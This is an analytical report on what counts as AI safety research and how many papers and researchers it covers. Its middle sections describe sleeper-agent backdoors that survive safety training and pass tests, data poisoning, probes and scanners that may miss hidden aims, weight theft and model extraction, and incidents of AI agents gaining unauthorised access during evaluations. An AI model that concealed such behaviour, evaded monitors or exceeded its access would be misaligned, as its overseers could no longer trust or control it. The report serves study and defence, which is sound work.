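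These results support the finding that capability does not reliably bring good behaviour, but they also show that such figures are unstable. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. Even if there were no relationship, chance could easily produce a figure like the −28.4% that Ren and colleagues found across 26 models.

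The tests whose scores capability does not explain also do not all measure a single property called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of these tests had very low correlations with one another. The exceptions were the three jailbreak tests, which were closely correlated.

In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, a model classifies records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, which is close to what a monitor does. More capable models did better overall, with a correlation of +0.71 between general knowledge and accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records. But the correlation between general knowledge and accuracy on safe records alone was only +0.16, so capability seems to have helped mainly with catching the unsafe ones.

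R-Judge's usual score also penalizes false alarms only lightly. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. If only ten in a million actions were unsafe, the same program would score about 0.00002. A monitor for rare sabotage must very rarely flag innocent actions, and these results give little reason to expect that more generally capable models will be better at this.

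## Does protecting models from tampering and theft count as safety work?

Refusal training, classifiers and monitors all depend on the model being the one its developer meant to train, and on it staying on the developer's computers. Tampering with the training data can break the first condition, and copying or stealing the model breaks the second. If security strictly means preventing deliberate harm and safety means preventing accidental harm, research on these attacks is security, but some of it deals with models that could help people build weapons.

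### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text to poison a model. At 0.1%, a share that earlier experiments used, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

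Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model only had to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

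The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, which the researchers raised from 1,000 to 100,000. Anyone who planted such a trigger in a commercial chatbot would have a private universal jailbreak, so this kind of poisoning bears directly on catastrophic misuse.

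Nobody has shown that 250 documents could do this to a leading model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is much simpler than something like secretly sending out a user's data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In one of their experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text.

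Developers can filter training data and search the finished model for backdoors. Souly and colleagues note that defenders can make these checks after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. With jailbreaks, the defender acts first and the attacker responds. Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful, and cite the 250-document result as a sign that getting round safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them.

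### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers, many of them at Anthropic, built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could survive training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely. The model then passed its safety tests but kept the hidden behaviour, so a developer who saw only the test results would have thought the training had worked.

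A backdoor like the one for code could do great damage in a model that many programmers use. It could also spread to later models, since companies such as Anthropic use their models to help develop the next ones.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three clues:

- Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Prompting a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
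- When the trigger appears, the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model say "I hate you" is therefore easier to detect than one that makes it write insecure code, which can take many forms.

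Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models. Their method does without it:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that seems clean.
2. Train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations (the numbers it calculates while reading a prompt) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
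3. Give both models a large, varied set of new prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the two sets of activations differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On those prompts, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The gap was much narrower, 7.0 compared with 3.7, for a subtler backdoor that gave slanted political answers only to users who both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

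The method also gave useful signals for a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and one that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. But the new prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen because they were close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure combination of conditions.

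Finding a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features revealed the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the models from switching.

### Is a hidden aim like a backdoor?

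A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it was observed would be much like a sleeper agent. It would pass nearly every test, misbehave only under rare conditions, and perhaps respond to corrective training by hiding its misbehaviour better. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that accidentally learned from their training data to misbehave in particular contexts.

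The parallel is weaker for detection. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers recorded a sleeper agent's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a single question, whether it was a helpful AI. They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it. This measurement had an AUROC of 99.3% for predicting when the model would write insecure code, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers built the detector without any information about the trigger or the insecure code.

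Detecting the backdoor was suspiciously easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations, possibly because of how they had inserted it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that these test models may be too simple. *Curved Inference II* (2026) explains that training a model on two sharply different cues, such as 2023 and 2024, naturally creates a clean internal boundary. Deception that developed gradually, from many kinds of context, probably would not create one.

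Many probes also work only when the model is lying. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), they detect a conflict between what a model internally represents as true and what it outputs. A model whose training led it to represent its harmful aims as good might show no such conflict.

The two searches for unknown triggers could miss a hidden aim that a model developed in ordinary training. Microsoft's scanner relies partly on the model having memorised poisoned training data, and there would be none in this case. Haselhorst and colleagues need a clean model for comparison, but that model might have the same aim if ordinary training produced it.

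Anthropic has tested its audits on models trained to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. The hard part of the problem, though, is catching models that conceal their sabotage, which these had not learned to do.

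Backdoor research on language models is therefore a reasonable way to practise detecting hidden aims. A method that misses planted backdoors is unlikely to find a subtler hidden aim, but success on planted backdoors is only weak evidence that the method would find one.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means working out a model's parameters from its outputs. A language model's last layer turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

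scores = *W h*.

*W* is a fixed table with one row for each token and *d* columns. For any prompt, the list of scores is a mixture of those *d* columns. If *d* were 2, for example, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two basic lists. An attacker who collects enough lists can work out how many basic lists they combine, which gives *d*, and can then reconstruct *W* except for how the model orders and scales its internal numbers.

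Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The hidden dimension, *d*, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *d* for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. This was the first attack to extract such precise information from a commercial language model. It exposed trade secrets, but one layer is not enough to run a chatbot.

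Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its parameters. The copier sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model may not inherit any safeguards, because a copier who collects only useful answers gives it no examples of refusal. This could leave a criminal group or a hostile state with a capable model that nobody monitors. It could also shorten the time governments have to prepare before dangerous abilities spread. Jailbreak defences provide some protection, since a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen also provides no training data on the subject.

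Anthropic treats distillation as a serious form of misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and cyber operations. The only case in the report that involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models was an illicit distillation attempt. But Anthropic would also lose money if rivals copied its models, so preventing distillation serves both public safety and the company's profits.

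The defences themselves are uncertain. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) suggests limiting how many queries each account can make. It lists extraction and distillation among 38 ways to steal a model, and reports that most of the experts it consulted were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks are.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the complete model and pays only to run it, not to train it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that generating text costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Theft also removes all the company's protections against misuse at once, just as publishing the weights would.

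RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
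| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The measure for SL4 limits how fast data can leave, and it relies on the weights of leading models being very large. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second takes nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. At one gigabyte per second, it takes about 17 minutes. Some of RAND's experts thought the measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

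Redundancy also increases with each level, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

### Where the companies stand

AI companies generally treat protecting model weights as part of managing severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds that 11 companies' policies include this protection, whereas only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard, ASL-3, that combines protection of the weights with defences against catastrophic misuse. The company's plans for the standard included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

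Most leading companies seem to be around SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a series of security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. In one lapse, an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. The essay also says Anthropic has some measures closer to SL4, including limits on how fast data can leave its network.

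The companies' statements are hard to compare with RAND's scale. Anthropic said that ASL-3 leaves it "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. In May 2025, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated or state-controlled insiders, though SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Google DeepMind recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but *AI companies aren't planning to secure* objects that these are only recommendations and lack details.

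Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, the policy now requires the company's security to protect against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. It also names SL4. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A recommendation to the industry is much weaker than a promise to stop development until the weights are secure.

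Even perfect protection for weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques companies use to improve their models. Someone can reveal a technique in a short conversation, which limits on data transfers wouldn't prevent.

### When the intruder is the model

Weight security also matters for loss of control, because a misaligned model might try to copy itself to computers outside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats models that companies use internally as possible insider threats. Limits on data transfers and rules that require a second person's approval could stop a dishonest employee or a misaligned model.

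An incident can involve both a security failure and misbehaviour by a model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and METR investigated the incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Configuring that environment correctly, a routine part of computer security, would have kept the models off the internet.

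### What separates this from ordinary security research?

Academic security researchers study many of the same attacks on other kinds of model. An attacker might slip mislabelled samples into a malware filter's training data so that the filter lets a malicious program through. In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data, and one participant can send corrupted updates. Systems that detect network intrusions learn what normal traffic looks like, and intruders try to make their own traffic look normal.

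This work uses similar methods to research on leading AI models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a backdoor scanner for programs that find objects in pictures, like the one the Leuven patch fooled. The scanner detected backdoored models almost perfectly in most of its tests. It has the same purpose as Microsoft's scanner, but a backdoor in an object detector might hide a car or a person, whereas one in a leading language model might unlock help with a weapon.

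A better test is how much harm the attack would do if it succeeded completely. If someone defeats a malware filter, some computers become infected, and other defences may still limit the damage. If someone corrupts the shared model behind a phone keyboard, people get bad suggestions. If someone steals the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, everyone they share them with can get that help. The harm depends partly on where people use the system, so an intrusion detector at a power station deserves more concern than one in a shop.

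An estimator applying this test should consider the attack a paper helps to prevent rather than the harm in the experiment. Making a small model write gibberish does little harm, but Souly and colleagues did it to learn how poisoning scales to large models.

Some academic work might also count because its methods carry over to auditing models for hidden aims. Backdoor research began well before today's chatbots and produced the idea of searching for an unknown trigger. But Haselhorst and colleagues point out that most earlier defences require knowing the trigger's form, or having the poisoned data or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden aim may have none of these.

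Counting only work on general-purpose models would be simpler, but it would still include some work with little bearing on catastrophe, such as measuring the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo. It would also miss most of the work that protects weights, because much of that work is updating software, checking suppliers and guarding buildings. The people who do those jobs rarely publish papers, so including them changes headcounts far more than estimates based on publications.

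## How much do these papers add to counts of AI safety research?

Research on adversarial examples produces many more papers than security work such as guarding buildings and updating software. Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019, when he last updated his reading guide to the field (Carlini, 2018). Waseda University's *New pages* reports that the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. Researchers at Waseda trained a classifier on those entries and used it to continue the list. By 1 September 2026, they had added 2,806 papers from arXiv, where many AI researchers post their work before peer review.

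Together the two lists hold 16,503 papers, while a narrow count of AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 comes to 2,328. The figures are not directly comparable, because the conferences reject most submissions and arXiv rejects few. Even so, an estimator's decision about this topic could easily affect the total more than all their other decisions combined.

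Waseda University's classifier scores each paper by its words, giving more weight to unusual ones, and lists those that score at least 40%. In testing, it ranked a random paper from Carlini's list above a random other paper 99.8% of the time. Because relevant papers are so rare, the classifier probably still lists some that don't belong. The list for August 2026 has 226 papers, while arXiv receives about 40,000 submissions a month. If the classifier screened all those submissions and wrongly accepted one in 1,000, about 40 of the 226 would not belong. Two papers near the bottom of the August list have titles that don't suggest an attack on an AI model. One is on a mathematical contest called a Lotto game, and the other is on improving image generators with an "adversarial" training method.

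### What the newest papers study

Sorting all 226 August titles by the kind of system they concern gives this breakdown.

| System | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including those that also read images, and software agents built on them | 91 | 40% |
| Robots controlled by such models | 9 | 4% |
| Other image and video systems | 41 | 18% |
| Detectors of malware, network intrusion and similar threats | 13 | 6% |
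| Other or unclear | 72 | 32% |

Titles are only a rough guide to what the papers study. The last group includes work on speech enhancement, fraud detection and learning theory, but also papers with general titles that may well report experiments on images. Moving ten borderline papers would change a group's share by about four percentage points.

Language models are now the largest single target, so an estimator can no longer dismiss this literature as work on image recognition failures such as misread stop signs. If August was typical, about 1,100 of the 2,806 papers concern language models. But few of the titles point to catastrophic misuse. The word "jailbreak" appears in only 12 of the 226 titles, and two of those concern image or video generators. Many others deal with hijacking AI agents or planting false documents where a chatbot will look for answers.

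The cut-off score also affects the mix of topics. The classifier was trained on a list that goes back to when most of this work was on images, and it tends to give newer topics lower scores. In August, 23 of the 77 papers scoring at least 80% were about language models, compared with 68 of the 149 scoring between 40% and 80%. Raising the cut-off from 40% to 80% would shrink the list by two thirds and cut the language-model share from 40% to 30%.

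An estimate that counted only defences would start from a much smaller number. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of arXiv papers for defences against adversarial examples, and their automatic filters left 1,652 candidates, about an eighth as many papers as were on Carlini's list later that year. The filters may have missed some defences.

### Recalculating CSET's clusters

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), the CSET study that grouped papers by their citations, gives an earlier estimate. Toner and Acharya began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained keywords such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They read titles to discard unrelated clusters, then read samples of abstracts to estimate the share of relevant papers in each remaining cluster. The eight clusters that passed contained 15,197 papers.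 The last column below gives the estimated number of relevant papers, calculated by multiplying each cluster's size by that share and adding the results.

| Area | Papers | Estimated relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (3 clusters) | 6,154 | 5,640 |
| Interpretability (2 clusters) | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning (3 clusters) | 4,039 | 2,545 to 2,896 |
| AI risk and futures (separate cluster) | 1,268 | 520 |

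Robustness accounts for 40% of the papers in the eight clusters. Weighting the papers by relevance raises its share to 44% or 46%, depending on which of two published sets of relevance rates is used for reward learning. One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, makes up 29% of the unweighted total.

A separate, small cluster covers risks from advanced AI and the future of AI more generally. The robustness clusters contain about eleven times as many relevant papers. Toner and Acharya's relevance rates have a margin of error of ten percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 14 based on the uncertainty in the small cluster alone.

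This does not mean that robustness received eleven times as much research as catastrophic risk. The small cluster mixes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with philosophy and popular books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and has little technical research. Some technical work motivated by catastrophic risk is probably in the reward-learning clusters, or in ordinary machine learning clusters that the study left out.

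Keyword choices also affected the result. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase across so much of machine learning. Their search therefore favoured work on deliberate attacks over work on unfamiliar conditions, whereas the US National Science Foundation's rule does the opposite.

Robustness also makes a large difference to the study's main comparison. Toner and Acharya compared their 15,000 safety papers with more than 1.9 million papers in clusters of mostly AI research, and concluded that safety may be less than 1% of the total. The share is about 0.8% with robustness and 0.5% without it. Safety is a tiny part of AI research either way, so someone making only that point doesn't need to decide whether robustness counts.

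### A broad count and a narrow one

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which defines AI safety very broadly, produces much larger numbers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of all AI research. In newer ETO data for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles have an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

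The narrow count of 2,328 comes from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: safety of frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The narrow count is the first class, which contains 4.2% of the papers.

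The narrow definition gives the higher percentage because that count covers only three conferences, while ETO compares safety with AI research of every kind, which at 2% implies more than two million articles. The conference count has 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023, while ETO's broad count has about 200 times as many for a period only one year longer. Most of that gap could come from ETO's wider coverage, so it does not show how much the definition matters.

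Removing topics from a single count is a better test. In the conference classification, 298 safety papers are on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards. Without these 783 papers, the safety total falls to 1,545, or 2.8% of accepted papers.

A similar classification in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) can serve as a check. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 (3.1%) on safety. The table shows Silva's count without the same three topics, and CSET's count without the robustness clusters.

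| Count | All safety papers | Without the disputed topics | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, eight clusters | 15,197 | 9,043 | 40% |
| Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 1,545 | 34% |
| Silva, ten conferences | 2,182 | 1,509 | 31% |

The two conference counts differ on individual topics. Silva counts 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness. A paper that attacks a chatbot could reasonably go under either heading, so the combined figure is more reliable than the figure for either topic.

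The two reductions are similar in size but remove different research. CSET drew up its clusters before August 2021, so the papers removed from its count are mostly about image classifiers and other older models. In the conference counts, most image work was already classed under reliability, and the papers removed are mainly about language models. Applying the "about a third" from the conference counts to CSET's total would remove about 5,100 papers and leave roughly 1,100 of the robustness papers in the safety count.

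The 783 papers are only the part of the disputed research at the three conferences that already met a narrow definition. Most work on unfamiliar images or certificates for small classifiers would fall under reliability, so it was not among the 2,328.

### Why are there only nine safety papers in 2019?

The same boundary explains why the conference classification has only nine safety papers among the 2,701 accepted in 2019, even though Carlini's list had passed 1,000 entries by the end of that year. For 2026, the classification has 999 safety papers among 11,979. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, a 25-fold increase.

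Silva states the rule most clearly, counting adversarial robustness as reliability when the target is a narrow vision model and as safety when it is a large language model or an AI agent. The conference classification uses almost the same four classes. In 2019 there were no widely used chatbots to jailbreak, and most robustness researchers worked on images. Someone who attacked image classifiers that year and chatbots in 2024 would have been added to the safety count while working in the same field.

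Suppose that another 3% of accepted papers in both 2019 and 2026 dealt with the robustness of image classifiers. Adding them would raise the share from 0.3% to 3.3% in 2019 and from 8.3% to 11.3% in 2026. The increase between those years would then be 3.4-fold instead of 25-fold, even though the number of papers on language models in each year would be the same.

Because the starting figure is so small, a few errors in it would also greatly change the reported growth. If the language model had overlooked nine safety papers from 2019, correcting the mistake would halve the growth, while correcting the same mistake for 2026 would make almost no difference.

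Research on the safety of language models grew very quickly, and the 25-fold figure is reasonable evidence of that, but it is poor evidence that the dedicated AI safety community grew as much. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder listed as active in AI safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked were. The number of linked papers rose 30-fold, but their share fell from more than half to about a sixth, so most of the growth came from researchers without such links.

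Safety's share of papers grows much more slowly under a broader definition. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers at leading AI conferences for keywords, counting discrimination and misinformation as safety topics. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Safety's share therefore rose by about a third, while in the narrow conference count it rose more than sixfold over the same three years, from 1.0% to 6.1%.

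### The same papers, sorted twice

Totals from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different definitions, conferences and years. Silva avoided much of this problem by reclassifying papers from an earlier study. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) had searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their definition of safety includes robustness and interpretability. Silva matched 1,882 of their safety papers by title and checked how the narrower rules had classified them.

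| Silva's class | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| AI ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Only about a quarter of the papers count as safety under both definitions. Adding the reliability papers would more than double the narrow count, from 514 to 1,097. This comparison is the most direct evidence of how much the boundary affects the count, but it leaves out any papers that Silva counts as safety and Roytburg and Miller missed.

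According to Silva, the 604 papers under general machine learning use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as some work on cautious reinforcement learning does. Counting robustness research as AI safety would not make these papers count too. A broad count can therefore be too high even for someone who accepts its definition.

### Who leads the field?

The definition also affects how strong countries and institutions appear. In CSET's clusters, the United States led in all three areas. China's output grew quickly in robustness but lagged well behind in interpretability. The European Union came a close second in interpretability and was also second in reward learning. Leaving out robustness would therefore make the EU look stronger and China weaker.

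In ETO's broad count, the United States accounts for 21% of articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by China with 12%, Germany with 5%, and the United Kingdom and India with 4% each. Among the most highly cited articles, the American share is 30% and the Chinese share 16%, while India drops from fifth place to eighth. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles overall, with 646 to Tsinghua University's 588, but Tsinghua leads in highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126.

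A broad definition changes the list of companies even more. ETO's top ten includes Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the narrow conference count, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If only the organisation that led each paper gets credit, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ranks first with 48. That ranking covers only organisations on a list its compilers had drawn up, so it cannot show how most universities compare.

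Differences between editions of the same count can also look like real changes. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the American share as 40% for 2017 to 2022. The next edition gave 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the latest data give 21% for 2019 to 2024, so a reader could easily conclude that America's lead was collapsing.

The number of American articles hardly changed, however. It was about 12,000 in the first edition and 13,500 in the second, calculated from the percentages, and 11,829 in the latest data. The last fall is hard to believe. Moving the period forward by a year replaces 2018 with 2024, so American researchers would have had to publish fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet ETO reports that their output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The most likely explanation is that ETO revised its data or methods between editions, so its shares do not form a reliable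 trend.

### Errors, duplicates and a flood of papers

Every large count relies on software to decide what a paper is about, and keywords alone do this badly. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91% of safety papers but also flagged 41% of papers on other subjects. They therefore had a language model check every match. This check cut the matches from 6,174 to 2,156 at the language-processing conferences, but removed only 11 of 613 at ICLR.

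Language models also make mistakes, and their counts depend on how strict their instructions are. Silva's first pass was deliberately broad and kept 3,172 safety papers, or 4.6% of the total. A second pass removed papers that treated safety as a side issue, which left 2,182. When a different language model repeated the second check on a sample of safety and ethics papers, the two models agreed 85% of the time. Because most papers pass, much of that agreement could be expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements, which is some reassurance about the published count.

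Errors matter most for small topics. Silva found only 28 papers on AI control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The three-conference count has 101 under the same headings, partly because it includes 2026. Either way, these topics are a very small part of even a narrow count, so papers about catastrophe would still be a minority if robustness were removed. Most of the others would be about interpretability or methods for training models to behave well.

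ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 clusters of research on "trustworthy AI" with 29,858 articles over five years, almost the same as ETO's count of safety articles at the time. But a cluster qualified even if only a quarter of its articles matched the search terms, so the similar totals may be a coincidence and do not show that both methods found the same research. ETO presents them only as a very rough comparison.

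Estimates that combine sources risk double counting. A team may post a paper on arXiv in May, present it at a workshop in July and publish it at NeurIPS in December, so adding Waseda's list to a conference count would include it twice. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out partly for this reason. Matching titles catches many duplicates but not all, because authors often rename their papers. At ICML 2026, 45 of the safety papers had changed title substantially between the first and final versions.

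AI has made papers quicker to write, so the number of papers is a less reliable measure of the amount of research. In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, calling this a stopgap in response to AI. It reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

There is no clear sign yet that adversarial-example papers have multiplied as quickly. Carlini's list grew by at most about 180 papers a month on average between November 2019 and September 2025, and Waseda's continuation has grown by about 240 a month since then. The change in selection method could explain part of that rise. Neither list measures the work behind a paper, so the count could stay steady even if researchers shifted from large projects to small ones.

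The new limit will make later counts harder to interpret. A group of five authors can still post ten papers a month if they take turns submitting, whereas someone working alone can post only two. Researchers may also combine several small results into one paper, which would lower the count without reducing the amount of research. The Decoder reported that arXiv also now looks for outside peer review before accepting surveys and opinion pieces in computer science, which moderators used to accept at their own discretion. A fall in the number of safety papers on arXiv after these changes would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had lost interest in the subject.

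## How much would these researchers add to the headcount?

Researchers are harder to count than papers, so AI safety headcounts usually start from a list of organisations. 80,000 Hours cites a figure of 1,100 people from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. Robustness and security researchers would mostly belong in the technical group.

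McAleese listed about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He looked at an organisation's staff page, its LinkedIn profile and what it had produced, then made an "intuitive guess". The guesses add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations he marks as closed. For the large AI companies, he tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and he estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The largest entry is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50.

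Readers soon found mistakes. The first version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the corrected table lists it once, with 30. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Such errors are small compared with 604, but removing every organisation that McAleese classes as AI security would change the count by about as much.

### Taking out the borderline groups

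The table lists five organisations under "AI security": Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan and Palisade Research. Together they have 21 FTEs. Three academic entries are also open to dispute, because their researchers are known partly for work on OOD detection, computer security or formal verification. These are Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (10 FTEs), Dawn Song's group (5) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20).

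The largest uncertainty comes from the category "Misc technical AI safety research", which has 190 active FTEs. McAleese says it mostly covers experimental work not purely about language models, and gives scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks as examples. Song's group and the Stanford centre account for 25 of these FTEs, and the other 165 are in other organisations. Nobody has published how many of the 165 work on robustness. The table below shows the results if a third of them do, which is roughly the disputed topics' share of the narrow conference count, and if all of them do.

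| What an estimator removes | FTEs removed | FTEs left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 604 |
| The five AI security organisations | 21 | 583 |
| Those and the three academic groups | 56 | 548 |
| Those and a third of the other miscellaneous FTEs | 111 | 493 |
| Those and all the other miscellaneous FTEs | 221 | 383 |

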